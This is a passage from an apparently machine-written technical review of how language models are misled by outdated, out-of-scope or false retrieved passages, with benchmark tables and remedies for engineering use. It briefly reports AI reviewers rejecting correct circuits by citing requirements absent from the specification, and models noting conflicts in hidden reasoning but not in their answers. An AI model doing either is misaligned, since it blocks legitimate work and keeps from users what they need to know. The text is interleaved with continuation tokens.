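| Qwen3-32B | 24.6% | 85.4% | 3.3% | 51.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.1% | 77.8% | 5.6% | 30.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 16.4% | 77.9% | 5.9% | 35.8% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 72.8% | 76.7% | 7.2% | 30.3% |
| Average | 29.3% | 75.4% | 3.9% | 38.1% |

Out-of-scope passages, which are true but about the wrong year or place, misled the models on more than a quarter of the questions they could answer unaided. Without OLMo-2-13B, this average lure rate falls to 20.6%. Some models also lost correct answers by abstaining. With only an out-of-scope passage in the prompt, 56.8% of the previously correct answers stayed correct and 12.2% became "Insufficient information".

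Adding the correct passage cut the lure rate to 0.9% for out-of-scope passages but only to 21.0% for false ones. This makes sense because the correct and out-of-scope passages are about different years and can both be true, while the correct and false passages contradict each other and the prompt contained nothing else to help the models choose between them.

The 21.0% averages two very different results. The false passage misled the models 3.9% of the time when it came after the correct one and 38.1% of the time when it came first. A false passage at the top of the search results would therefore be in the more influential position. The passages followed the question in this test, so the first passage was also the nearest to the question, and its advantage could come from either its order or its closeness.

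Some of the answers counted as known were lucky guesses. On a sample of 200 questions, Wang and colleagues shuffled the answer options into three orders, and only 62% of the answers that were correct in the original order were correct in all three. For the answers that stayed correct, the lure rate fell from 27.7% to 18.4% for out-of-scope passages and from 71.1% to 55.3% for false ones. Models may therefore be somewhat harder to mislead about things they know well, which fits the 2024 finding about probabilities.

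The type of mismatch probably matters too. The lure rate was 73.6% when the out-of-scope passage was about a different thing with the same name, such as another Adams Township in Ohio, and 7.6% for questions about natural variation between places. These groups came from different question sets, so the type of mismatch may not explain the whole gap. Similar names are common in engineering, where a manufacturer may sell several versions of a part under nearly the same number. A supplement of 25 questions used passages that were true under a different condition, much like the Helm example. The lure rate was 21.0% for those passages, compared with 65.1% for false ones, but there were only 10 to 15 questions per model.

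### Recognising that a passage does not apply

The models may have made these errors because they did not detect the mismatch. Wang and colleagues tested this by asking the same models, in separate prompts, whether each passage applied to the question. The models classified every correct passage and 96.0% of the false ones as applicable. This was the right answer even for the false passages, because they were still about the right time and place. The models correctly classified only 62.4% of the out-of-scope passages, even though each one named its own year, place or subject. Results varied widely between models, with Gemma-3-12B getting 194 out of 200 right and Qwen3-32B getting 91.

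Models sometimes chose the lure even after correctly judging that a passage did not apply. They chose it 66.1% of the time when they had judged an out-of-scope passage applicable, and 20.3% of the time when they had judged it inapplicable. OLMo-2-13B accounts for much of the latter figure, choosing the lure in 38 of 61 cases, while the other five models averaged about 12%. Even Gemma-3-12B, the best judge of scope, chose the lure on 13 of the 99 questions for which it had rejected the passage.

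The judgement and the answer came from separate prompts, so a model might have noticed the mismatch when asked about it but not while answering. Either way, an engineer may still get the wrong answer from a system that correctly judges a retrieved clause irrelevant but leaves it in the prompt.

### Telling the model to use only applicable passages

An obvious response is to put the rule in the prompt. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with an instruction to use only passages that apply to the exact subject, time and conditions of the question. It also told the models not to correct the passages from outside knowledge, and to choose "Insufficient information" when the applicable passages were missing or in conflict. The table shows how the answers changed, from the original prompt to the one with the instruction:

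| Passages in the prompt | Correct answer | Lure | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope only | 56.8% → 7.0% | 29.3% → 15.1% | 12.2% → 77.9% |
| False only | 17.9% → 13.9% | 75.4% → 69.4% | 6.4% → 13.2% |
| Correct only | 98.7% → 91.3% | 0.6% → 3.1% | 0.2% → 0.8% |
| Correct and out-of-scope | 98.8% → 93.8% | 0.9% → 1.9% | 0.0% → 2.0% |
| Correct and false | 77.1% → 42.3% | 21.0% → 12.6% | 1.7% → 44.5% |

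Explicitly instructing the models to ignore passages about a different scope halved the lure rate for those passages, but almost entirely because the models abstained. They also withheld answers they knew, so correct answers fell to 7.0%. The models were mostly doing what the instruction asked, but they still chose the lure 15.1% of the time, and OLMo-2-13B did so 62.6% of the time.

When models received both a correct and a false passage, the instruction prevented about eight wrong answers in every hundred cases but also removed about 35 right ones. The models again differed sharply. Gemma-3-12B abstained in 99.4% of these cases and Qwen3-32B in 7.2%.

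When the prompt contained only the correct passage, the instruction lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, and most of the lost answers became wrong choices rather than abstentions. Most of the loss came from Qwen3-8B, which fell to 77.9%, and Qwen3-14B, which fell to 81.3%. The other four models stayed at 93% or above. The longer prompt may have confused the smaller models, but the instruction changed several rules at once, so the experiment cannot show which change caused the loss.

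Whether this is a good trade depends on the questions. If the model already knows most of the answers, the instruction discards much of its knowledge. An engineer asking about a private design or a recent revision loses less, because the model had little chance of being right without the correct clause. After an abstention, the engineer also knows to search again. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting correct answers, lures and abstentions together, since the lure rate can fall while many correct answers are lost.

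### When passages contradict each other

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, studied disagreement between the passages in a prompt, with 5,781 samples and seven models. They sorted the conflicts into six types, and three of these have a verifiable right answer. In misinformation conflicts, true evidence appears beside a plausible fabrication. Temporal conflicts involve statements that were valid at different times, and inferential conflicts involve lines of reasoning that lead to different conclusions. The table shows the accuracy of six of the models:

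| Model | Inferential | Misinformation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.6% | 61.5% | 68.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 44.3% | 54.6% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.4% | 38.6% | 65.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44.1% | 51.4% | 64.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38.4% | 46.0% | 49.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.8% | 27.5% | 19.5% |

Temporal conflicts are the most like the problem engineers have with releases. The leading models of 2025 still got about a third of them wrong. Some of the errors may be due to the difficulty of the questions, which include medical cases and logic puzzles.

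The other three types call for a balanced summary of passages that take different perspectives, describe different things with the same name, or state the same fact at different levels of detail. The researchers estimated how much each passage contributed to the summary by removing passages in every combination and calculating how much less probable the summary became each time. For Llama-3.1-8B, the first passage accounted for 69.0% of the total contribution when the passages described different things with the same name. These prompts contained about three passages on average, so an even share would be roughly a third. All seven models favoured the first passage, and shuffling the passages at random did not remove the bias.

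In two open-weight models, a simple classifier trained on the models' internal signals could tell prompts with conflicting passages from consistent ones fairly reliably for most conflict types. As with the scope judgements, the information was present in the model but often did not determine the answer.

### Long documents from the web

These tests mostly used short statements. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *HealthContradict*, used complete web pages, 2,347 words long on average. The set has 920 pairs of pages, one answering a health question correctly and one incorrectly, for 81 yes-or-no questions such as whether coffee can help with weight loss. The correct answers rest on scientific evidence that experts had identified. The table gives the accuracy of six of the eight models:

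| Model | No page | Correct page | Incorrect page | Correct, then incorrect | Incorrect, then correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B | 83.8% | 87.6% | 41.5% | 70.2% | 63.2% |
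| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3% | 76.7% | 54.7% | 66.0% | 68.5% |

The correct answer is "no" for 73.5% of the items, so always answering "no" would come close to most of the scores in the first column. The incorrect page lowered accuracy for every model, by 38 points for GPT-4.1 mini. The prompts with pages told the models to answer from the page, so part of the loss comes from models following that instruction. With both pages in the prompt, all four models with seven or eight billion weights did worse than with no page.

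Meditron3-8B is Llama-3.1-8B with further training on medical texts. An incorrect page changed 31.9% of its right answers, compared with 58.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The domain-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B gained more from correct pages than the general version did, but it also lost more from incorrect ones. Training on a field does not by itself seem to make a model better at rejecting errors about that field.

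GPT-4o was 13.4 points more accurate when the correct page came first, Qwen2.5-7B was slightly more accurate when it came last, and page order made almost no difference to Meditron3-8B. Gracia found a preference for the second passage in a different task. Five models, with 7 to 235 billion weights, saw an original and a corrected passage of EU law and had to choose which one applied. They picked the corrected passage 53.4% of the time, which is close to chance. The four larger models chose whichever passage came second in 82% to 95% of their answers. When each passage carried its date and a label identifying the correction, those four chose correctly at least 99% of the time.

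These results show that a passage's position often influences the answer, but not that the first passage always has the most influence. The only reliable way to find out which position matters in a particular system is to test both orders on it.

### Newer models

In the most recent test, published in November, Luo, Rath and colleagues (*Choosing a Side is not Enough*, 2026) wrote documents supporting wrong answers to questions in health, psychology and economics. They used only questions that all five of their models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.6-27B, could reliably answer. The models adopted the document's wrong answer more often than not. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept to their own knowledge more often than the other three.

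The models could also have protected the user by pointing out the conflict, but only about a third of the answers did so. They mentioned it least in psychology, where the documents misled them most. Gemini and the two open-weight models noted the conflict more often in their reasoning, which chat applications usually hide, than in the explanation that the user receives.

Luo and colleagues also placed the documents in realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more of the high-stakes tasks than the other models. GPT-5.4 usually did the task, and when it did, it corrected the error more often than the others. An engineer may prefer a corrected answer, but the model also has to mention the correction so that the engineer can fix the faulty document.

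A document can be out of scope because it is outdated. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had changed, and counted how often an outdated document turned a right answer into a wrong one. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without documents, but adding one outdated document per question made 74 of its 83 correct medical answers wrong.

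These figures depend heavily on the prompt's wording. With a plain heading giving the document's year, outdated text overturned 37% of a Qwen model's right answers and 30% of a Llama model's, close to the 29.3% for out-of-scope passages in October's test. Adding an instruction to follow the document wherever it conflicted with the models' prior knowledge raised the rates to 75% and 66%. Many retrieval systems include such an instruction because it prevents invented answers when the documents are right.

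When instructed to follow the document, four open-weight models lost 17% to 35% of their right answers about software, compared with up to 91% in medicine. Ahmed and colleagues used only 60 software cases and do not establish why the rates were lower for software. Giving the models the current date as well as the document's date changed their answers only slightly.

*TeleResilienceBench* (Gajjar, Ojo and Shah, 2026) tests a related fault, in which a model has to continue a flawed line of reasoning. The researchers had a very small model answer telecom questions, kept 818 that it got wrong, and gave the first half of its reasoning on each to eight other open-weight models. The best, Gemma 4 with 31 billion weights, reached the right answer 29.1% of the time on average across seven subjects. On questions about classifying 3GPP documents, no model exceeded 16.7%. When the models were wrong,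 they more often gave a different wrong answer than the one the inherited reasoning supported. The scores are low partly because the questions are hard, since the small model had failed all of them. But a team that passes one model's reasoning to another still can't count on the second model to correct the mistakes in it.

### How far this carries to engineering documents

In the October test, the lure rate was only 0.9% when an out-of-scope passage appeared beside the correct one. However, every passage in that test states its own scope, and a clause cut from a standard may not include its release number. Without that number, a Release 4 clause reads like a false statement about Release 5, and the two releases' clauses contradict each other when they appear together. The 21.0% rate for false passages is therefore probably the better guide for unlabelled clauses. The models' near-random choices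 between unlabelled versions of EU law support this. The low rate should hold only for collections in which each passage carries its release, which systems that track releases ensure.

A lure rate also covers only questions that a model can answer from stored knowledge, whereas engineers use retrieval mainly for questions that it can't. A model asked about a private design has no correct answer stored, and the 2024 finding about probabilities suggests that it would follow a wrong passage even more readily. A test of this would use an invented standard, give the model only the wrong release of that standard, and count how often it abstains.

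A model that trusted its stored knowledge more would reject more false passages, but also more genuine updates. Suppose a model learned in training that a session key may last 24 hours, and it then receives a new clause that sets the limit at 8 hours. It cannot tell from the text alone whether the clause is a later revision or a mistake. Models currently accept nearly all updates; in the study of outdated documents, they followed up-to-date evidence in 97% to 100% of trials. Keeping wrong passages out of the prompt and labelling the rest therefore matters more than hoping that a model will reject the wrong ones.

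The test format could skew the results in either direction. Multiple-choice questions list the lure as an option, which may make models more likely to choose it. They also list "Insufficient information", which the prompts in the 5G threat studies did not offer. In a free answer, a model could mention both values and explain the difference, though the November results suggest it often won't mention the conflict. Engineering passages are also longer than one sentence, and the health pages show that long documents can mislead models too.

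The October test used small models that could not reason before answering. Larger models with reasoning may be much better at the simple check of comparing a release number in the question with one in the passage. The tests on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 used false or outdated documents, but none included a matched pair of false and out-of-scope passages. There appear to be no published tests of either kind of passage on Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, and none on engineering standards with any leading model of 2026.

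## Reducing the harm of wrong context

A model can repeat errors from its documents, or fail to use the new or private facts they supply because it relies on what it learned in training. Either problem can produce the outdated 24-hour limit in the gateway example. Filtering by release keeps out some wrong passages. To handle the rest, engineers can change the prompt, add a step that judges the passage, adjust the model's output, or check the finished work.

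### Telling a model which source to prefer

In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of such instructions using 3,629 questions about dated news events. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote three passages: one supporting the right answer, one supporting a planted wrong answer, and one without the answer. Each model also answered every question without a passage. If a model answered correctly without a passage but later received the false one, its stored knowledge conflicted with its context.

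About half of the questions concern events from before the models' knowledge cutoffs, and the rest concern events from November 2024 to April 2026, after them. Five models answered both halves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered only the newer questions. Three of the prompts matter most:

- Both sources: use the passage and your own knowledge, and if they disagree, give the answer you believe.
- Check the passage: decide whether it is sufficient and trustworthy, then answer mainly from it or abstain.
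- Knowledge first: the passage may be deliberately misleading, so trust your own knowledge in a conflict.

The table gives the results for the older events. The rates for the knowledge-first prompt combine the published figures for questions each model could answer unaided and those it could not.

| Model | False passage followed: both sources | Check the passage | Knowledge first | Correct with true passage: both sources → check |
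|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 52.7% | 77.4% → 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 64.1% | 82.9% → 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 66.0% | 84.2% → 65.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 22.0% | 92.3% → 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 25.2% | 85.8% → 64.2% |

With the checking prompt, every model followed more false passages and did worse on true ones, abstaining on many of them. A fluent false passage can easily pass a check for relevance and coherence. On 902 of the newer questions, Lai and Huang told the models to prefer the passage without checking it, and all five followed false passages more often than with the both-sources prompt. The full checking prompt did less harm than this instruction, so the damage probably comes from the rule about which source to prefer, not the check.

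The knowledge-first prompt cut the rate of following false passages by 9 to 27 points and changed accuracy with true passages by less than one point. It helped much less when the model had little relevant knowledge. On the 902 newer questions, o4-mini still followed 75.2% of the false passages, down from 82.3%, and lost 2.5 points of accuracy with true passages. Another prompt, which told the model to answer from memory and then compare its answer with the passage, did not reduce the rate.

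The drawback could be greater in engineering, where a revised standard contradicts what the model correctly remembers of the previous release. Lai and Huang do not report results for such updates separately. Their passages also had no source or date, which an engineer could use to settle a conflict.

Asking a model to point out the conflict may not be enough either. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on contradictory records about a user. The models were better at describing a contradiction than at asking the question that would resolve it.

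### Debating whether to trust a passage

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust Context*, built a method that judges each passage before using it:

1. The model answers the question without the passage. The system counts the answer as confident if its average probability is at least 0.90.
2. The model answers again with the passage.
3. Two copies of the model debate. The defender has the passage and argues for it. The critic has only the question and argues that the passage is wrong.
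4. A third copy reads the debate and rules the passage reasonable or unreasonable. The ruling that holds until the last round is final.
5. If the passage is reasonable, the system gives the answer based on it. If not, it gives the model's own answer when that was confident, and otherwise abstains.

The test had 600 questions from *ClashEval*, half with a correct passage and half with an altered one. The comparison prompt contained the passage and four solved examples. The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows what share of passages must be wrong before the debate gives more correct answers than the comparison prompt.

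| Model | Correct passage, plain → debate | Altered passage, plain → debate | Break-even share of wrong passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.3% → 95.7% | 9.0% → 29.7% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% → 94.7% | 42.3% → 54.5% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 99.7% → 95.3% | 16.3% → 49.9% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 98.7% → 91.0% | 43.0% → 47.9% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.7% → 95.0% | 9.7% → 28.4% | 17% |

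Every model did better with the debate when the passage was altered and worse when it was correct. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did worse overall with the debate, even when half of the passages were wrong. If a team's search returns a wrong passage one time in ten, the debate would lower the number of correct answers for all five models. The debate might still be worthwhile if a wrong answer does much more harm than an abstention, because the scores count both as failures.

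As in the original *ClashEval* tests, small errors were harder to catch. With the debate, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered 33.3% of questions correctly when the alteration was slight and 68.4% when it was extreme. In a simpler version, where both debaters had the passage, longer debates made the judge trust the passage more. Claude Sonnet 3.7's accuracy on altered passages fell from 50.3% after one round to 24.7% after five, while its accuracy on correct passages rose from 61.7% to 99.3%.

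In the gateway example, the critic might confidently output 24 hours and cause the judge to reject the Release 5 clause as wrong. The system would then give the outdated limit. For a private design, the model has no confident answer, so rejecting the passage makes the system abstain, which is safer.

### Adjusting how strongly a model follows its context

A team can also adjust the model's output directly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, trained two small models, each about a tenth the size of the one they wanted to control. One learned to follow its passage and the other to keep to its stored knowledge. At every step, all three models score each possible next token, and the system combines the scores:

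adjusted score = large model's score + α × (passage follower's score − knowledge keeper's score)

Suppose the large model gives "24" a score of 3 and "8" a score of 2, so it would choose "8" with a probability of 27% if these were the only options. The passage follower scores "24" at 1 and "8" at 4, and the knowledge keeper scores "24" at 3 and "8" at 1. With α = 0.5, the adjusted scores are 2 for "24" and 3.5 for "8", and the probability of "8" rises to 82%. With α = −0.5, it falls to 3%.

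The researchers tested this on questions that the large model could answer unaided, each with a passage stating a different answer. Their score, out of 100, is higher when a model gives the passage's answer. Qwen2.5-72B's score rose from 42.6 to 89.3 on one question set, and Llama-3-70B's rose from 38.1 to 66.7. Instructing the models to follow the passage raised their scores only to 52.3 and 53.1. Negative values of α lowered the score, as intended.

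But those passages were false, so a high score means that the model repeated more errors. The method applies the same α to a correct clause and an outdated one, so the team has to know in advance how reliable its documents are.

Strong settings also reduced accuracy on other tasks. On a sample of MMLU, a general knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B fell from 86.5% to 83.1% at α = 2 and to 85.0% at α = −2. On questions that combine facts from several sources, it fell from 54.5% to 46.6% and 48.0% respectively. With α between −1 and 1, the losses were at most about two points. The method needs the model's token scores, which limits its use with closed models, although it worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo using only the five most probable tokens.

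### Checking circuits with programs

Programs can check a circuit without relying on the model's judgement. *Benchmarking LLMs for Verilog Design Flows* (2026) recommends starting with the check that needs the least computation. A program first looks for syntax errors, undeclared signals and mismatched connections, then simulation tests the circuit's behaviour, and formal equivalence checking follows for complicated designs.

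Compiling a design catches syntax errors but not errors in how it behaves. In *LLM-enabled Behavior Driven Development Workflow for Formally Verified Hardware Designs* (2026), the Verilog-trained model CodeV wrote valid syntax for 133 of 156 tasks, but only 56 of its designs passed simulation.

Simulation can miss errors if its tests are weak. *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) inserted small faults into the correct designs in RTLLM, a widely used benchmark, and counted how many the benchmark's tests caught. Of the 46 designs that could be audited, 72% had tests that caught fewer than 95% of the faults. Three sets of tests caught none, and two of those missed an inverted main output. Real errors may be harder to catch than inserted ones. When *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had twelve language models review the same 42 designs, they missed 28 of 504 real errors and 9 of 504 inserted ones.

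Formal equivalence checking either proves that a circuit matches its reference or finds an input on which they differ. It can also run out of time, which *GRADE-RTL* (2026) counts as a failure, so a design that fails may still be correct. In *NotSoTiny* (2025), the proof covers only input sequences up to a fixed length. A team has a reference when it reworks a circuit without changing its behaviour, but usually lacks one for a new circuit. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes one system that uses a software model of the circuit instead.

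A reference can also be wrong. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026) found three VerilogEval problems whose prompts ask for one behaviour while the tests expect another, so a design can pass only by disobeying the prompt. Wrong context limits every check in a similar way. If a circuit and its tests both come from the Release 4 clause, the circuit will pass with a 24-hour limit.

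### When the model writes its own tests

Engineers rarely have tests ready for a new circuit. A model can write them, but they may be wrong. In one case from *VHDLSuite* (2026), a model wrote both a design and its tests. The design was correct, but it failed until someone fixed a wrong expected value in the tests.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation*, measured how often such tests are wrong. Their system chooses the best of ten circuits:

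1. A model writes ten circuits for one specification.
2. A small model writes five tests from the specification alone, with five similar tests from a collection as examples.
3. A simulator runs every circuit on every test and groups the circuits that pass and fail the same ones.
4. The small model reads each circuit without the test results and votes three times on whether it is correct.
5. Each group's score is 0.6 × the share of tests passed + 0.4 × the highest share of favourable votes for any circuit in it. The system picks the best group, then the circuit in it with the most favourable votes.

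Averaged over nine models, this raised the share of correct circuits from 54.0% to 65.1% on VerilogEval v2 and from 53.2% to 68.3% on a set of 56 harder problems. The weaker models gained most, while GPT-5's score on VerilogEval v2 fell from 85.9% to 84.0%. An earlier selection method, which used tests written by GPT-5, lowered its score to 78.2%. Part of each drop may come from sampling, because the system chose among ten random attempts while the baseline used the model's most probable answer.

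Yang and colleagues compared the small model's tests with the benchmarks' hidden tests. On VerilogEval v2, the generated tests passed 12.8% of the wrong circuits and failed 47.3% of the correct ones. On the harder problems, the rates were 6.6% and 49.6%. Discarding every circuit that failed the generated tests would therefore remove about half of the correct ones.

How much a pass means depends on how good the model was to begin with. *AutoVeriFix* (2025) defines a false positive rate for this:

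false positive rate = 1 − correct designs that pass ÷ all designs that pass

At the VerilogEval v2 rates, if 50 of 100 circuits are correct, about 26 correct and 6 wrong ones pass, so about 20% of the circuits that pass are wrong. If only 10 are correct, about 5 correct and 12 wrong ones pass, and the share that is wrong rises to nearly 70%.

Adding a second opinion helps less than the separate error rates suggest, because the two methods tend to fail on the same cases. In 533 cases where the ten circuits included both correct and wrong ones, the tests alone picked a wrong circuit 38.1% of the time and the votes alone 24.8%. If their errors were independent, both would fail in 9.4% of cases, but both failed in 16.1%. For state machines, which specifications often describe incompletely, both failed in 25.8% of cases. Yang and colleagues suggest that the tests and the votes can be based on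 the same misreading of the specification, though some problems are hard for both. Letting the small model see the test results before voting lowered accuracy by about 4.5 points, because it tended to repeat them.

A larger model can review the code without running it. In Mahmud's test, eleven of the twelve models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty circuits, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8% and GPT-5.4 rejected 28.9%. The models often justified these rejections with requirements that were not in the specification. Asking GPT-4.1 to give its reason before its verdict raised its accuracy from 70% to 86%, mostly because it rejected fewer correct circuits.

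### Tracing claims and asking experts

A simulator can't test a written answer about a standard, so a team can require the model to give the release, clause number and exact words behind every claim. A program can then find the clause and compare the text. This check would catch an invented standard, like the one a 5G model cited, or a Release 4 quotation in an answer about Release 5.

The program cannot check whether the clause supports the claim or whether an exception elsewhere changes it, as in the Helm example. If the published text is wrong, as with the message-type number in RFC 1534, the quotation will still match. An expert has to check these points against both the standard and its list of corrections.

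Experts also miss things. Bhadra's own set of 60 design tasks required a person to approve each reference circuit and its hidden tests. One person gave every approval, and 14 of the test sets still caught fewer than 95% of inserted faults. A second, independent reviewer might have found some of the gaps. Experts have limited time, so they should probably concentrate on what the programs cannot decide, such as which release applies, what the specification leaves open, and whether a test expresses the requirement.

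### What to report about a remedy

In *MISLEADQA*, Wang and colleagues recommend reporting correct, misled and abstaining rates together, and this advice applies to remedies too. On newer events, the checking prompt in *FutureBench* reduced the share of false passages that Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed from 71.6% to 60.9%. Of the 247 answers that stopped repeating the false claim, 243 became abstentions and four became correct. The prompt also lowered the model's accuracy with true passages from 71.6% to 56.0%.

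A fair test gives all three rates, with and without the remedy, for each of these prompts:

- No passage, to establish what the model already knows.
- The correct passage alone, to measure what the remedy costs when the search works.
- A wrong passage alone, to measure how often the model is misled, abstains or recovers.
- The correct and wrong passages together, in both orders.

None of the three remedies has results for all of these. Lai and Huang never put a true and a false passage in the same prompt, Zhou and colleagues do not list abstentions separately, and the proxy-model score measures only whether a model follows its passage. These tests used false statements, so an engineering team should also test with passages from the wrong release. It also needs to estimate how often its own search returns a wrong passage, because the debate method can help or hurt depending on that share.

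For a check on circuits, the equivalent figures are the share of wrong circuits it accepts and the share of correct ones it rejects. A team should choose any threshold or weight, such as the 0.90 in the debate or the value of α, using different questions from those used for the final score. There appear to be no published results for the debate or proxy-model methods on the leading models of 2026.

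## Deciding between prompt context and a retrained model

If better prompts and checks still leave too many errors, a team can train the model further, so that the field's facts or working habits enter its weights. It can also combine the two by training a model and then giving it retrieved passages. The options differ in what they need at the start and in how a team keeps them up to date:

| Option | What changes | What the team needs | How to update it | Typical failure |
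|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written guidance and solved examples | The text before the question | An expert to write it, and cases to test it on | Edit the text | The model copies an example or follows a procedure that does not fit |
| Retrieval | The passages added to each question | Documents and a search index | Replace the document and index it again | The search returns a wrong or incomplete passage |
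| Further training | The weights | Hundreds to many thousands of checked examples, computing power, and a model that allows training | Write new examples, train and test again | Old facts persist, or other skills get worse |
| Training with retrieval | Both | All of the above | Replace documents for facts, retrain for behaviour | The trained model uses passages badly |

Prompt context takes little preparation, but the team pays for its tokens with every question. Training costs more at the start but may allow the team to use a smaller, cheaper model.

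Prompt context is easier to revise than a retrained model, because replacing a clause in a document is quicker than training and testing the model again. It is also easier to carry over to a newer model, since the team can reuse the text after retesting it, while trained weights work only in the model they were trained for.

Confidentiality depends on who runs the model. A prompt to a commercial service sends the company's documents outside, but a company that runs an open-weight model itself can keep both its prompts and its training data on its own computers. Information is easier to delete when it is stored outside the model's weights. Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Learning by Doing*, describe a service from their company, Zep, that writes procedures for AI agents from records of earlier work. When someone deletes a record, the service withdraws every procedure that cites it,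 whereas a fact learned in training has no such link to its source.

### Guidance improved by repeated trial

Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution*, make the best-known case for the prompt. Their system improves written guidance automatically and leaves the answering model's weights alone:

1. The model answers training questions with the current guidance, and a program marks the answers.
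2. A supervising agent reads the task description, the working methods it wrote in earlier rounds and their scores. It then writes a new method, which may include steps such as sorting the errors by pattern.
3. An editing agent follows the method, studies the marked answers and revises the guidance. The guidance is a set of files with rules, examples and sometimes code that selects the relevant parts for each question.
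4. The model answers separate validation questions. The system keeps the better version of the guidance and starts another round, up to five in total.

DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the questions on four benchmarks, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B answered those on AI safety. All scores are out of 100:

| Benchmark task | Without → with guidance | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the accounting tag for a figure | 58.0 → 75.0 | 17.0 | 29% |
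| Work out the ingredients of a chemical reaction | 6.0 → 20.0 | 14.0 | 233% |
| Name a disease from its symptoms | 63.7 → 89.2 | 25.5 | 40% |
| Predict the criminal charge in a Chinese case | 36 → 70 | 34 | 94% |
| Recognise unsafe requests | 54 → 80 | 26 | 48% |

The average relative gain is 89.1%, but the average absolute gain is 23.3 percentage points. Chemistry has the smallest absolute gain and by far the largest relative gain, because the model started at 6%. Without chemistry, the average relative gain would be 53%. With the guidance, the model answered 14 more of the 100 chemistry questions correctly but still got 80 wrong.

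*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), an earlier method that accumulates a list of lessons, came second with an average relative gain of 70.7%. On the accounting test it scored 71%, compared with 75% for the new system and 73% for the new system without its supervising agent. Most of the gain therefore comes from having an agent edit the guidance based on marked errors.

General models given the guidance also beat specialised models on the two benchmarks where Ye and colleagues had a specialised model for comparison. On criminal charges, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 70 with guidance, and the best law-trained model in the benchmark's own results scored 56. DeepSeek-V3.1 is a very large general model, so the gap may owe much to size. In the safety comparison, both models have eight billion weights, and Qwen3-8B with guidance scored 80 against 72 for Llama Guard 3. But the system built its guidance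 from the benchmark's own training examples, which Llama Guard 3 probably never had. A fair test of prompting against training would have been to train DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-8B on those examples, which Ye and colleagues did not do.

Guidance written for DeepSeek-V3.1 transferred unevenly to smaller models. The accounting guidance, whose two best versions had 1,500 and 20,000 tokens, raised the scores of three smaller models by 12 to 48 points. The legal guidance, at about 44,000 tokens, added 18 points for Qwen3-8B but only three for Llama-3.3-70B and two for Gemma3-4B (from 1 to 3, a relative gain of 200%). The chemistry guidance had 86,000 tokens, more than the small models could use effectively, and they could not produce valid answers, so the researchers left that test out. Small models handle long prompts worse, but the tasks with the longest guidance were also hard, so length may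 be only part of the reason for the weaker results.

Guidance tuned to one task may not help with another. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), automatically improved prompts raised scores by 7.1 points on the task they were written for and lowered them by 0.3 points on others.

### Written procedures for agents

Agents often receive guidance as skills. A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts or templates, that the agent can open when needed. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks, with and without skills curated by experts.

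The expert skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. Success rose from 23.9% to 39.6% on industrial and physical systems and from 29.5% to 48.4% on cybersecurity. Gains on other tasks may be smaller, because the researchers rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

For three combinations, the agents also wrote their own skills before starting work. These made them worse than having no skills at all:

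| Agent software and model | Change with expert skills (points) | Change with the agent's own skills (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 | −11.5 |

Some agents never opened the skills they had written. Others put effort into writing skills when the task itself needed that effort, or followed confidently worded but wrong instructions. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) found that self-written skills worked better than none but worse than human-written ones.

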